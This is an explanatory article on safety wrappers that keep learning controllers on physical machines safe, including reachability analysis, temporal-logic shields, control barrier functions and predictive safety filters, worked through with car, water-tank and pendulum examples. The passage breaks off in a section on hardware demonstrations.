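# Safety wrappers around learning controllers: high confidence, independence from the learner and minimal intervention

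## What is a safety wrapper, and what is asked of it?

A safety wrapper is a layer of software between a learning controller and the machine it drives. The wrapper checks each action the controller proposes. If the machine can still stay safe after that action, the wrapper lets it through unchanged; otherwise, the wrapper changes it. Engineers have built such layers for cars, drones, walking robots and fighter aircraft. Names for them include safety filter, shield and run time assurance. The learner is the controller together with the algorithm that updates it. Learners improve by trying actions, some of which would wreck a physical machine.

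### The machine and the learner

Control engineers describe a machine by its state, a list of numbers that, together with the controller's commands, is enough to predict what the machine does next. For a car driving straight at a wall, the state is the distance to the wall and the speed. Distance alone is not enough, because a car 9 m from a wall may be parked or moving at 100 km/h. An action is whatever the controller can set at each step, such as the throttle or the brakes, and a policy is the controller's rule for choosing an action in each state.

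A dynamics model is a function that gives the next state from the present state and the action. No such model is exact. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review that brings the various kinds of wrapper under one description, therefore give the model a third input and write it as

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k),

where x is the state, u the action and d a disturbance. The disturbance covers everything the rest of the model leaves out: wind, a worn motor, plain modelling error. The range in which the designer assumes d to lie is the disturbance bound, and a good deal hangs on it later.

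Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that find a good policy by trial and error. After each step the learner receives a reward, a single number that scores the step, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. The reward for one action carries little information about the others, so the learner has to try those too. One common method is to take a random action with some small probability and otherwise take the action that looks best. If that probability is one in ten and the learner controls a car that takes ten commands a second, the car gets a random command about once a second, which is harmless in a simulator.

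Algorithms also differ in which experience they can use. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes on-policy methods, which need actions chosen by the learner's current policy, from off-policy methods, which can also learn from actions chosen in other ways, for instance by a human demonstrator. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used on-policy algorithm, and soft actor-critic is a widely used off-policy one. The difference matters for wrappers because a wrapper that changes actions gives the learner experience that its own policy did not produce.

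### Why one step ahead is not enough

A simple calculation shows that a wrapper fails badly if it only predicts the next state and refuses any action that leads straight into a crash.

A car driving towards a wall at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² has a stopping distance of v²/(2 × 5) = 100/10 = 10 m. At 9 m from the wall, a crash is already certain, even though at ten commands a second the car will not hit the wall in the next step, whatever the controller does. If it brakes fully from that moment, it reaches the wall after about 1.4 seconds, still moving at 3.2 m/s. A wrapper that checks only one step ahead lets the car continue at full speed until the wall is about a metre away. Even if the car then brakes fully, it hits the wall at 9.5 m/s.

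An unsafe action usually causes failure later, by leading to a state from which no later action can prevent it. Nearly every introduction to the subject makes this point in some form. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, uses the example of a car whose steering angle is wrong for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but no later steering can keep it there.

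The car is z metres from the wall and moving at v metres per second. The failure set is the set of states the machine must never reach, which here means every state with z < 0, where the bumper is past the wall's surface. A safe set is a set of states outside the failure set that the machine can stay in forever, given the right actions. For the car, one safe set is all states with z ≥ v²/10, where the car has at least its stopping distance left. Full braking keeps the car in this set. While the car brakes, z and v²/10 both shrink at v metres per second, so any room to spare at the start is still there when the car stops. Full braking is therefore a fallback controller, which is a controller that reliably holds the machine in the safe set and that the wrapper can use when it refuses the learner's action.

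The car at 9 m is in neither set, because it has not failed but is not safe either. This is why Hsu and colleagues warn against treating "everything outside the failure set" as safe.

Since the car cannot brake harder than 5 m/s², z ≥ v²/10 describes the maximal safe set, meaning the largest one possible. The states in which the car is parked short of the wall form a smaller safe set, with "stay parked" as the fallback, but a wrapper built on that set would never let the car move. Hsu and colleagues note that it is usually not difficult to find some safe set, but it is difficult to find one large enough to be useful.

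### What the wrapper does with an action

Formally, a wrapper is a map φ that takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action that the machine executes: u_executed = φ(x, u_proposed). Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) use the same map, in slightly different notation, in their aerospace tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, as do Wabersich and colleagues. An intervention is any step at which the executed action differs from the proposed one.

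Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the learner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. The car would then be 10.99 m from the wall at 10.2 m/s and need 10.4 m to stop, so the wrapper allows the action. The learner then proposes the same acceleration for another tenth of a second. This would leave the car 9.96 m from the wall at 10.4 m/s, needing 10.8 m to stop. That state is outside the safe set, so the wrapper has to apply a different action.

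Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the options into three.

- **Replacement** substitutes some safe action for the refused one, such as the fallback controller's, which here means full braking at 5 m/s².
- **Projection** moves the proposed action to the nearest safe one, which here means braking at about 2.1 m/s², just enough to stay in the safe set.
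- **Masking** offers the learner only safe actions from the start, so that it would have had to choose a braking rate between 2.1 and 5 m/s².

The basic wrapper in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) monitors the stopping margin, which is the room left if the car began to brake now. When the margin falls below a threshold, the wrapper blends the learner's command with a braking command at a fixed ratio.

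The map does not depend on where the proposed action came from, so the controller inside can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to recover when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a wrapper fitted to the jets less than two years earlier, took over. It rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

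A wrapper is least restrictive if it allows every action after which some controller can still keep the machine safe. It is conservative if it also refuses some safe actions. Hsu and colleagues state the ideal as two conditions on φ. The output must be safe whenever a safe action exists, and φ(x, u) must equal u whenever the proposed action u is safe. "Safe" here means that the next state stays in the maximal safe set for every disturbance within the bound. The car's wrapper meets both conditions, whether it uses replacement or projection, because the car's maximal safe set can be written down in one line, which nobody can do for most robots.

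### The three requirements

People judge safety wrappers by a standard from *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, a paper about a small quadrotor by Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017). In their view, any general framework for safe learning should have three properties, which they called high confidence, modularity and minimal intervention.

High confidence means that the framework can keep the system safe with high probability, given the available knowledge about the system and its environment. This matters because a collision can injure someone, destroy the machine or end the learning process. Earlier demonstrations of learning on real machines relied on manual precautions: a trained pilot stood ready to take over an autonomous helicopter, a car practised power slides on an empty test track, and an aerobatic quadrotor flew inside a safety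 net. Fisac and colleagues objected that handing control to a pilot is itself a well-known cause of accidents, and that none of these precautions carries over to other settings. They did not think training in simulation solved the problem either, because small differences between the simulator and the real machine can disrupt a neural network policy.

The qualifier about available knowledge is important because any guarantee about what a machine will do depends on a model of the machine, and holds only as far as the model does. Hsu and colleagues make the same point in reply to critics who take safety guarantees for a promise of absolute safety. A wrapper offers a list of conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular kind of failure. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a wrapper also needs fresh estimates of the state, with justified error bounds, and enough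 lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching. The car, for example, travels a metre during a delay of a tenth of a second.

Modularity, or independence from the learner, means that the framework works with any learning algorithm without changes to it. Fisac and colleagues noted that deep neural networks had succeeded in video games and simulators, but are so hard to interpret that one can say little about how the system will behave while it is still learning. If the learner cannot guarantee safety, the guarantee has to come from outside it. Some older methods did build safety into the learner. One let the learner switch only among a few controllers designed in advance, which gave solid guarantees but left it little room to learn anything new. Hobbs and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that engineers who have verified a wrapper do not have to verify it again each time someone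 updates the controller inside, and that the verification gets no harder as that controller grows more complex.

Minimal intervention means that the framework interferes with learning only when safety strictly requires it, and returns control to the learner as soon as possible. Learning depends on exploration, and the learner can't try an action that the wrapper blocks. Returning control is a separate requirement because a wrapper could intervene only when necessary and still brake the car to a standstill every time it took over.

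In the same year, a group working in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, arrived at much the same list. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, started from rules written in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the tank never overflows" or "an opened valve stays open for three seconds". They computed a wrapper, which they called a shield, from these rules and a coarse model of the environment. Its two properties were correctness and minimum interference. Their example is a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before any sensor could detect a fall. The guarantees also held regardless of the learning algorithm, to an extent the paper spells out, because they depended only on the learner's inputs and outputs.

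The two lists differ. Fisac and colleagues asked for safety with high probability, whereas a shield is correct if no permitted run ever breaks a rule, provided the real environment behaves as the coarse model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues also defined minimum interference precisely enough to prove that a shield achieves it. The shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, that action creates a chance of a violation that no later choice can rule out. Interference is therefore minimal relative to what the designer knows, and a better model might show that a forbidden action was harmless.

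Newer work has similar requirements. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) aims for both safety and a limit on restrictiveness, which lets the wrapper override the controller only when a safe continuation is unlikely to exist. It also assumes independence from the learner, so the controller inside the wrapper may pursue any objective and may ignore safety altogether.

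### Where the requirements collide

The sharpest conflict is between high confidence and minimal intervention, and it arises in setting the disturbance bound. Suppose the road may be wet, and the car can then brake at only 4 m/s², so that its stopping distance from 10 m/s grows to 12.5 m. If the designer allows for rain, the wrapper intervenes 2.5 m too early on every dry day. If not, the car begins to brake 10 m from the wall in the wet and hits it at about 4.5 m/s. Fisac and colleagues' general rule is that the bound should be as tight as possible, to leave the learner free, yet wide enough to contain the model's errors. Independence from the learner also causes problems. Masking needs a learner that can accept a changing list of actions, and replacement and projection give on-policy algorithms experience they were not designed for. A learner with no information about the wrapper may also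 keep proposing the same unsafe action at the edge of the safe set, so that control switches rapidly back and forth, which engineers call chattering. It is still unclear how much of this is unavoidable. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that a learner trained and then deployed inside a least restrictive wrapper can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails, even if it learns without knowing about the wrapper. But the theorem assumes a perfect wrapper, and Hsu and colleagues judge that nobody can compute one for most robots of practical interest. Real wrappers give up some permissiveness, robustness, generality or speed of computation to get the rest.

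## How can the safe region be computed in advance?

For most machines, the maximal safe set has no simple formula like the car's z ≥ v²/10. The designer has to compute a safe set, or propose one and prove that the machine can stay inside it. There are three main ways to do this before the machine starts to move. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the maximal safe set numerically from a dynamics model. Shield synthesis solves a similar problem on a simplified model with finitely many states, and can handle rules about the order of events. A control barrier function is a formula that the designer proposes, together with a limit on how fast its value may fall.

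### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The method starts from a margin function l(x), which is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive everywhere else. Designers usually use the distance to the failure set, so for the car l is z, the distance to the wall. This margin depends only on the car's current position, not its speed.

What the wrapper needs is the smallest margin the machine will ever have from now on. Fisac and colleagues obtain it by treating safety as a game between two players. One player picks the controls and wants this smallest margin to be large. The other picks the disturbance, anywhere within the disturbance bound, and wants it to be small. The outcome under best play by both is the value function,

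V(x) = inf_β sup_u inf_{t ≥ 0} l(x(t)),

where u is the whole future course of the controls and β is the disturbance player's strategy, a rule for responding to them. ("Inf" and "sup" are, roughly, the smallest and largest values.) If V(x) is zero or more, some way of driving the machine avoids failure forever, whatever the disturbance does within its bound. If V(x) is negative, the disturbance can force a failure. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 are therefore exactly the maximal safe set.

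For the car moving towards the wall, V = z − v²/10, which is the distance left over after full braking. At 10 m/s, V is 2 m when the car is 12 m from the wall and −1 m when it is 9 m away. If the disturbance bound also covers the wet road, where the car brakes at 4 m/s², the worst case becomes V = z − v²/8. V at 12 m and 10 m/s is then −0.5 m, so that state is no longer in the safe set.

The second player can be a real agent. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, where one aircraft is the controller and the other, whose pilot may do anything, is the disturbance. The rules of the game also give the disturbance a small advantage, because its move at each instant may depend on the controller's move at that instant. This rule is useful even when the disturbance is wind, which does not react to a pilot,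 because a guarantee has to cover every way the wind might blow, including the one that is worst for whatever the pilot happens to do.

Nobody can try out every possible future, so the computation relies on a recursion. With time in steps and f giving the next state, it is

V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }.

The smallest margin from now on is the lesser of the margin now and the smallest margin from the next step on. To solve this equation, a computer first sets V equal to l everywhere and then applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass accounts for one more future step. For the car at 9 m and 10 m/s, with ten steps a second, V starts at 9, turns negative on the fourteenth pass and settles at −1 on the twentieth, which covers the two seconds the car needs to brake to a stop.

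In continuous time f gives the rate of change of the state instead of the next state, and the recursion turns into a differential equation. Once V has stopped changing from pass to pass, the equation reads

0 = min{ l(x) − V(x), max_u min_d ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d) }.

This is the safety form of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which gives the method its name. The gradient ∇V measures how strongly V depends on each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the machine moves. Since the smaller of the two terms is zero, neither can be negative. The first term being nonnegative means that the smallest future margin is never larger than the present one, and the second that some action always keeps V from falling. At least one term must be zero, so either the present is the most dangerous moment or the best the controller can do is hold V steady.

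In the car example, the distance z shrinks at v metres per second and the speed changes at u metres per second squared, so V = z − v²/10 changes at a rate of −v − (v/5)u. Full braking (u = −5) makes this rate zero. Accelerating at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s makes the rate −14 metres per second, so V falls from 2 m to zero in about a seventh of a second.

### The switching law

V supplies both parts of a wrapper. Its sign tells whether the state is safe, and its gradient tells which action is safest. Fisac and colleagues combine them in one rule:

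- where V(x) > 0, execute the learner's action;
- elsewhere, execute κ*(x), the action u that maximizes min_d ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d).

The rule can allow any action by the learner in the interior of the safe set because a machine that moves continuously must cross the boundary to leave. A controller that acts correctly on the boundary is therefore enough to keep the machine inside. This makes the wrapper least restrictive, and the rule does not depend on how the learner works.

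On the boundary, Fisac and colleagues replace the learner's action with the safest one, though they note that they could have used projection instead. They chose the safest action because, according to the model, it raises V fastest, which helps if the model is somewhat wrong. They also let the disturbance bound vary from state to state and estimate it from flight data.

The law assumes that the wrapper checks V continuously, but a digital wrapper checks it only at intervals. When the car at 12 m accelerates for a tenth of a second, as before, V drops from 2 to 0.59. Because V is still positive, the law allows the second burst of acceleration too, and V ends up at −0.86. A digital wrapper should instead compute V for the predicted next state, or switch a little early, at V(x) ≤ ε for some small positive ε. Wabersich and colleagues use ε = 0.02 in a pendulum example to absorb the numerical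 error in V itself. Switching early leaves the learner less room but preserves the guarantee, because the set of states with V(x) ≥ ε is also a safe set for any ε above zero, as Fisac and colleagues proved.

### Why the cost explodes

Except in simple cases like the car, V has no formula, so the computer stores its value at every point of a grid over the state space. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for a machine with two state variables and a trillion for one with six. A standard drone model has twelve variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate), so its grid would have 10²⁴ points.

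Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the safe set for a model car on a small race track, described by five variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turning rate). They used a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17, or about 159 million points. At low speed the safe set reaches almost to the edge of the track, and it shrinks inwards as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. Halving the grid spacing in all five dimensions gives 32 times as many points, and the time step must also be halved to keep the calculation stable, so the work grows about 64-fold. Wang and colleagues put the limit on standard hardware at about six variables.

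Faster computation only slightly increases the number of variables a grid-based solver can handle. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that handles a three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds and a four-variable one, with 31 grid points per variable, in 16 milliseconds. Earlier users typically spent minutes to hours on each case and then treated V as a fixed lookup table. The faster solver allows a robot to recompute its safe set when the wind or the obstacles change. But at 31 points per variable, each added variable multiplies the number of cells by 31, so handling one more variable in the same time requires a roughly thirtyfold gain in speed.

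It is better to avoid large grids. Some models can be split into smaller parts that share a few variables, and Bansal and colleagues report exact results from such a split for a quadrotor with ten variables. If the parts do not separate cleanly, the designer can treat the variables that link them as disturbances. The result is still safe but conservative, because the analysis uses worst-case values for variables the machine actually controls. Fisac and colleagues used a simple model from the start, treating their quadrotor as a point mass moving up and down. Others approximate V with a neural network, which scales to much larger models but no longer guarantees that the computed set is safe.

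### Shields from temporal logic

Some safety rules cannot be expressed as a set of physical states that the machine must avoid. For example, whether a valve may close now can depend on when it opened. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields handle such rules, with a hot-water tank as the running example.

The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows out at between 0 and 1 litre per second. When the inlet valve is open, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second, and when it is closed, nothing flows in. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, so a learner operates the valve and tries to find an efficient routine. The learner must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and it must keep each new valve setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

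**The specification.** The designer writes the rules in temporal logic, with one time step per second. The rule against overflowing is G(level < 100), where G means "at every step". The rule for a valve that has just closed is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

where each X means "one step later". If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. A standard algorithm turns these formulas into an automaton, a device with finitely many states that changes state at each step according to what happened. It enters an error state as soon as someone breaks a rule. To apply the three-second rule, the automaton has to keep track of how long the valve has had its present setting, which is exactly the information missing from the water level.

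A second automaton, the abstraction, describes what the tank can do. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres each second, since at least as much water flows in as out. With the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1 litre each second. The abstraction leaves out the heater and the water temperature because no safety rule depends on them. It may be crude, but it has to allow everything the real tank can do.

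The two automata define a game in which each state is a pair of states, one from each automaton. At each step the environment picks an observation consistent with the abstraction, and then the system picks a valve setting. The system loses if the specification automaton ever reaches its error state. For the tank, the game has 602 states after Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the lost states into one and all the trivially won states into another. This count is consistent with a hundred water levels times six valve phases (open or closed, for one, two, or three or more seconds), plus the two merged states.

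The computer starts with all states except the error state. It deletes every state where, for some observation, no valve setting leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until no more states can be deleted. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the system can obey the rules forever. This is the same recursion as the one for V, but with a margin that takes only two values, safe and failed.

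The shield then allows any action that leads into the winning region. It can work by masking or by replacement. With replacement, the learner can also give the shield a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

A full tank, at 100 litres, breaks the rule. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, a level of 98 or above could reach 100, so the computer deletes those states. If it has to stay open for two more seconds, the computer deletes 96 and above for the same reason. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead, one second later, to 96 litres with two seconds still to go. The computer has deleted that state, so the shield blocks the action. At 93 litres, the level can rise at most to 95, then 97, then 99 before the valve can close. The shield therefore does not let the valve open above 93 litres.

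A wrapper that looked only one second ahead would open the valve even at 97 litres, and the wear rule would then hold it open while the tank overflowed.

The lower limit works the same way. Once the valve closes, it stays closed for three seconds, and up to 3 litres may flow out. Closing it at 3 litres could therefore empty the tank, while closing it at 4 leaves at least 1 litre, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

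Opening the valve at 94 litres would often be harmless, for instance if someone is drawing water at the time. The shield still blocks it, because the abstraction doesn't rule out the cases where it would do harm.

The shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. If the valve wears out and lets through 2.5 litres per second, the level rises faster than the abstraction permits. The construction counts this as a win for the system, so the shield allows every action from then on. An engineer who uses a shield should probably treat that state as an alarm.

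The computation a shield requires depends on the size of the specification and the abstraction, not on the complexity of the rest of the environment. This is an advantage for the tank, where only the level and the valve matter. It helps much less with a drone, because someone would have to cut each relevant variable into ranges, and the number of combinations grows just as it does on a grid. Wider ranges mean fewer states, but they make the shield more conservative, because it must be safe for the worst position within each range.

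### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function does not need a grid. The designer proposes a function h(x) that is zero or positive on the intended safe set and negative outside it, and the wrapper keeps h from dropping below zero.

The idea goes back to a theorem that the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Wabersich and colleagues state it in terms of h: a machine stays in the set if and only if, at every point of the boundary, h is not decreasing. (The boundary has to be smooth enough for this to make sense.) A wrapper could apply this directly and do nothing until h reaches zero, but then it has to act abruptly. A control barrier function extends the condition into the interior of the set. It requires

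dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. A function h is a valid control barrier function if, at every state in the set, the machine has at least one available action that satisfies this condition.

Some robots set their speed directly, such as a slow wheeled robot whose motors reach the commanded speed almost at once. For such a robot, let h be the distance to a wall in metres and let α(h) = 0.5h. Since h falls at the robot's approach speed, that speed may be at most 0.5h, which is 2 m/s at 4 m from the wall, 1 m/s at 2 m and 0.5 m/s at 1 m. If the robot starts 4 m away and always drives at the limit, its distance after t seconds is 4e^(−0.5t) metres, so it keeps getting closer to the wall but never touches it.

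The wrapper enforces the condition by projection. For many machines the action enters the equations of motion linearly, so that the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. The wrapper then solves

minimize ‖u − u_learner‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimize is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear, and a small computer can solve it many times a second. Suppose the robot is 4 m from the wall and the learner's command is to move towards it at 3 m/s and along it at 1 m/s. The nearest allowed action is to move towards the wall at 2 m/s and along it at 1 m/s, so the wrapper reduces only the speed towards the wall. The safest action would have been to back away from the wall, and it might not have included the sideways movement.

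The control barrier function makes small changes to the learner's actions, but it makes more of them than a least restrictive wrapper would. A robot that can stop instantly is safe at any distance from the wall, so a least restrictive wrapper would let it approach at 3 m/s until it was almost touching. The control barrier function starts to slow it 6 m away. This distance depends on the choice of α. With α(h) = 5h, the same robot may approach at 3 m/s until it is 60 cm away.

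Wabersich and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated pendulum balanced upright, with a motor limited to 3 newton-metres. The pendulum had to stay within 0.3 radians of vertical, about 17 degrees. At that angle gravity exerts a torque of about 5.9 newton-metres, nearly twice what the motor can deliver, so much of the permitted range is unsafe. For six seconds the incoming commands swung between full torque in each direction to try to break the limits. Computing V on a grid of 101 × 201 points took about a minute on a laptop. The resulting wrapper had a clearly larger safe set than the control barrier function, but its commands still chattered at the boundary, a problem the control barrier function eliminated.

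### Why a valid h is hard to find

The slow robot was an easy case because it can stop at will. For a car, which cannot, the obvious choice, h = z, fails because the rate of change of z is −v, which does not contain the acceleration u. If the car's current speed violates the condition, no action can fix it at that moment. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that starts at the wall and is heading into it at the speed of light. Because its distance is zero, h = z counts it as safe.

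Kim therefore separates candidate barrier functions from valid ones. Any smooth function h whose set {h ≥ 0} avoids the failure set is a candidate. It becomes valid only when someone has shown that the real machine, with its motors and brakes, can satisfy the condition everywhere in that set. According to Kim, robotics papers often skip this step. They then in effect prove only that the robot is safe if a controller exists that keeps it safe.

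A common remedy for h = z is to apply the condition twice, which engineers call a high-order control barrier function. The first application gives a speed limit, v ≤ γz, where γ is the slope of α. The second restricts how fast the car may approach that limit, and this is where the acceleration appears. With γ = 0.5, a car at 10 m/s has to keep 20 m from the wall, although it can stop in 10 m. At 30 m/s it has to keep only 60 m away, although it needs 90 m to stop. The formula is too strict at low speed and lets the car crash at high speed because it doesn't account for how hard the car can brake. Wang and colleagues found the same problem on their race track, where their high-order barrier function classed many states as safe from which the model car could no longer stay on the track.

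Choosing a different slope does not remove the problem. To follow the limit v = γz towards the wall, the car has to brake at γv. If its brakes can provide at most 5 m/s², it can follow the limit only at speeds up to 5/γ, which is 10 m/s for γ = 0.5 and 2.5 m/s for γ = 2. With a steep α, the learner can approach the wall at speed but may then need more braking than the car has, while a shallow α requires less braking but slows the car when it is still far from the wall.

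In Kim's simulations, a robot with inertia and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² crossed a 10 m square with ten round obstacles, 100 times for each setting. With slopes of 1 and 2, it never collided, but with a slope of 5 it collided in 50 to 82 percent of runs, depending on its top speed. With a simpler wrapper, which only required the predicted position two time steps ahead to be free of obstacles, it collided in 87 to 93 percent. Simulated robots that set their speed directly never collided, whichever wrapper was used, so a demonstration on such a robot is weak evidence that a wrapper would protect a machine with momentum. Kim points out that the runs without collisions do not prove that slopes of 1 and 2 are valid.

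For the car, h = z − v²/10 is a valid choice, because full braking keeps it constant and so the condition can always be met. This h is the value function V from the reachability analysis, and in general V satisfies the condition wherever it is smooth. But even with the same safe set, the two wrappers behave differently. At 12 m and 10 m/s, h is 2, and with α(h) = 0.5h the condition becomes −10 − 2u ≥ −1. The car then has to brake at 4.5 m/s² or more, whereas the reachability wrapper would still let it accelerate at 2 m/s². The control barrier function allows that acceleration only if α has a slope of 7 or more.

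Using V as h also brings back the grid. Designers can avoid it by searching for a polynomial h with sum-of-squares optimization, which proves the condition for a whole region at once, without sampling. This technique needs a polynomial model, and Wang and colleagues note that it scales poorly as the number of variables and the degree of the polynomials grow. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026), which uses the technique, still describes finding a valid h under input limits as challenging. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) calls this a hard problem and turns to the backup set method, which needs only a small safe set, such as "standing still", and a fallback controller that can bring the machine there. Any state from which the fallback controller reaches the small set without a failure on the way is also safe. Designers don't have to write down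 the boundary of this larger set, because the wrapper can simulate the fallback controller from the current state while the machine is running.

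## How can a wrapper check safety while the system runs?

A wrapper can check an action without a map of the whole safe set. It only needs to determine whether the action leads to a safe state, which it can often do by computing a rescue from that state. If the rescue works in the model, the wrapper allows the action. This method needs no grid, but the computation has to run while the machine is moving, usually in the fraction of a second between two commands.

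### Switching to a trusted controller

The simplest way to rescue the machine is to switch to a controller that engineers already trust. The Simplex architecture does this. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh and colleagues on upgrading control software safely. The machine has two controllers, an experimental one that may contain faults and a simple, reliable one. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switch gives control to the reliable controller before the machine crosses a safety limit.

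The monitor can compare the system's current state with a safe set computed in advance, or it can simulate what the reliable controller would do from that state. Hobbs and colleagues call the first kind explicit and the second implicit. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system is implicit. It predicts the path of its one fixed recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a buffer added, would hit the terrain.

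For the car driving at the wall, the reliable fallback controller is full braking. When the learner outputs the same two bursts of acceleration, starting 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the wrapper simulates each one followed by full braking. The simulated car stops 59 cm from the wall after the first burst but hits it after the second, so the wrapper allows only the first. The formula z ≥ v²/10 gave the same decisions, but this wrapper needs only a model, a fallback controller and one small safe set, the states in which the car is parked short of the wall.

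Such a small safe set is called a terminal set. A simulation of a few seconds that ends there shows that the machine can remain safe forever. Hobbs and colleagues give further examples, such as an aircraft circling in a holding pattern and a spacecraft coasting on a closed orbit around its target. They also point out that a computer checks the simulated path only at separate moments, so the path could leave the permitted region between two of them. Shorter time steps or a safety margin deal with this.

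The designer also has to decide when the learner gets control back. An unlatched wrapper returns it as soon as the danger condition ends, which can make control switch rapidly back and forth (chattering). A latched wrapper waits for a separate release condition. The F-16 system, for instance, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path that clears the ground.

### The predictive safety filter

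Simulating full braking shows only whether full braking works. If the car could avoid an obstacle by steering but not by braking, the wrapper would class a safe state as unsafe. A predictive safety filter searches for a rescue instead of testing a fixed one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set out a version for nonlinear machines. Leaving model error aside for now, the filter solves this problem at every step:

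minimize ‖u₀ − u_learner‖ over the actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}, subject to

- x₀ is the current state, and x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i);
- every state x_i and every action u_i stays within its limits;
- x_N lies in the terminal set.

The number of steps N is the horizon. The quantity to minimize depends only on the first action, u₀, and the rest of the plan serves to prove that u₀ is safe. The machine executes u₀, and the filter solves the problem again at the next step. If a valid plan can start with the learner's action, the minimum is zero and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter returns the closest action that can start a valid plan, which is called projection. In the car example, the plan replaces the second burst of acceleration with braking at 2.1 m/s² for a tenth of a second and then at 5 m/s² until the car stops just short of the wall.

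The filter must not steer the machine into a state where the problem has no solution. Suppose the filter has found a plan, the model is exact, and the machine executes the first action. The machine is now in the plan's second state, and the remaining N − 1 actions still respect every limit and end in the terminal set. Adding one action, chosen by a controller that keeps the machine inside the terminal set, gives a complete plan of N actions. So the next problem has a solution, and the same argument applies at every later step. For the car, the remaining plan is "brake fully for two seconds", and the added action is "stay parked".

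Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. It requires the optimization problem to have a solution at the first step. After that, no action the learner proposes can make the problem unsolvable, because the proposed action appears only in the quantity to minimize, not in the constraints.

The solver can still fail with the looser kind of terminal set that Wabersich and Zeilinger allow. The controller for this set keeps the machine within its limits but may let it drift out of the set, so the added action may not complete a valid plan. When the solver fails, their filter shortens the horizon by one step, because the leftover plan always solves the shorter problem. It shortens the horizon again after each further failure, until it finds a full plan or the machine reaches the terminal set, where the terminal controller takes over. If the solver runs out of time, the machine can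 follow the last plan to its end, as Hobbs and colleagues note, provided the computer has stored it.

Model error is more serious, because a gust of wind can push the machine to a state from which the old plan no longer works. The 2018 filter guards against this by tightening the limits on later steps of the plan, which leaves room for correction. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, added a second problem to solve when the original has no solution. Its constraints are soft, meaning that a plan may break them for a penalty, so it always has a solution and the wrapper always has an action to execute. They proved that following these solutions brings the machine back towards the states where the original problem is solvable, though the machine may break a limit on the way.

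The terminal set can be much smaller than the region it lets the learner use. In a simulation from the 2018 paper, a learner had to swing a pendulum upright without going more than five degrees past vertical. The terminal set contained only slow swings within 30 degrees of hanging straight down. With a horizon of 20 steps, the learner swung the pendulum upright after eight attempts, about 30 seconds in total, and never broke the limit. Without the filter, the same learner broke the limit.

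Designers can also add requirements to the planning problem. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint that makes the machine settle towards a reference, such as the path a driver assistance system should follow. The constraint restricts the learner further, so it suits lane keeping better than free exploration.

### From a model car to a humanoid

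Tearle and colleagues gave an early hardware demonstration with a 1:28-scale radio-controlled car on a track 80 cm wide. Their model has six state variables, roughly the most that a grid can handle, and includes the nonlinear tyre forces that matter when a car corners hard. The filter ran on a laptop at 80 steps per second and planned 60 steps (three quarters of a second) ahead.

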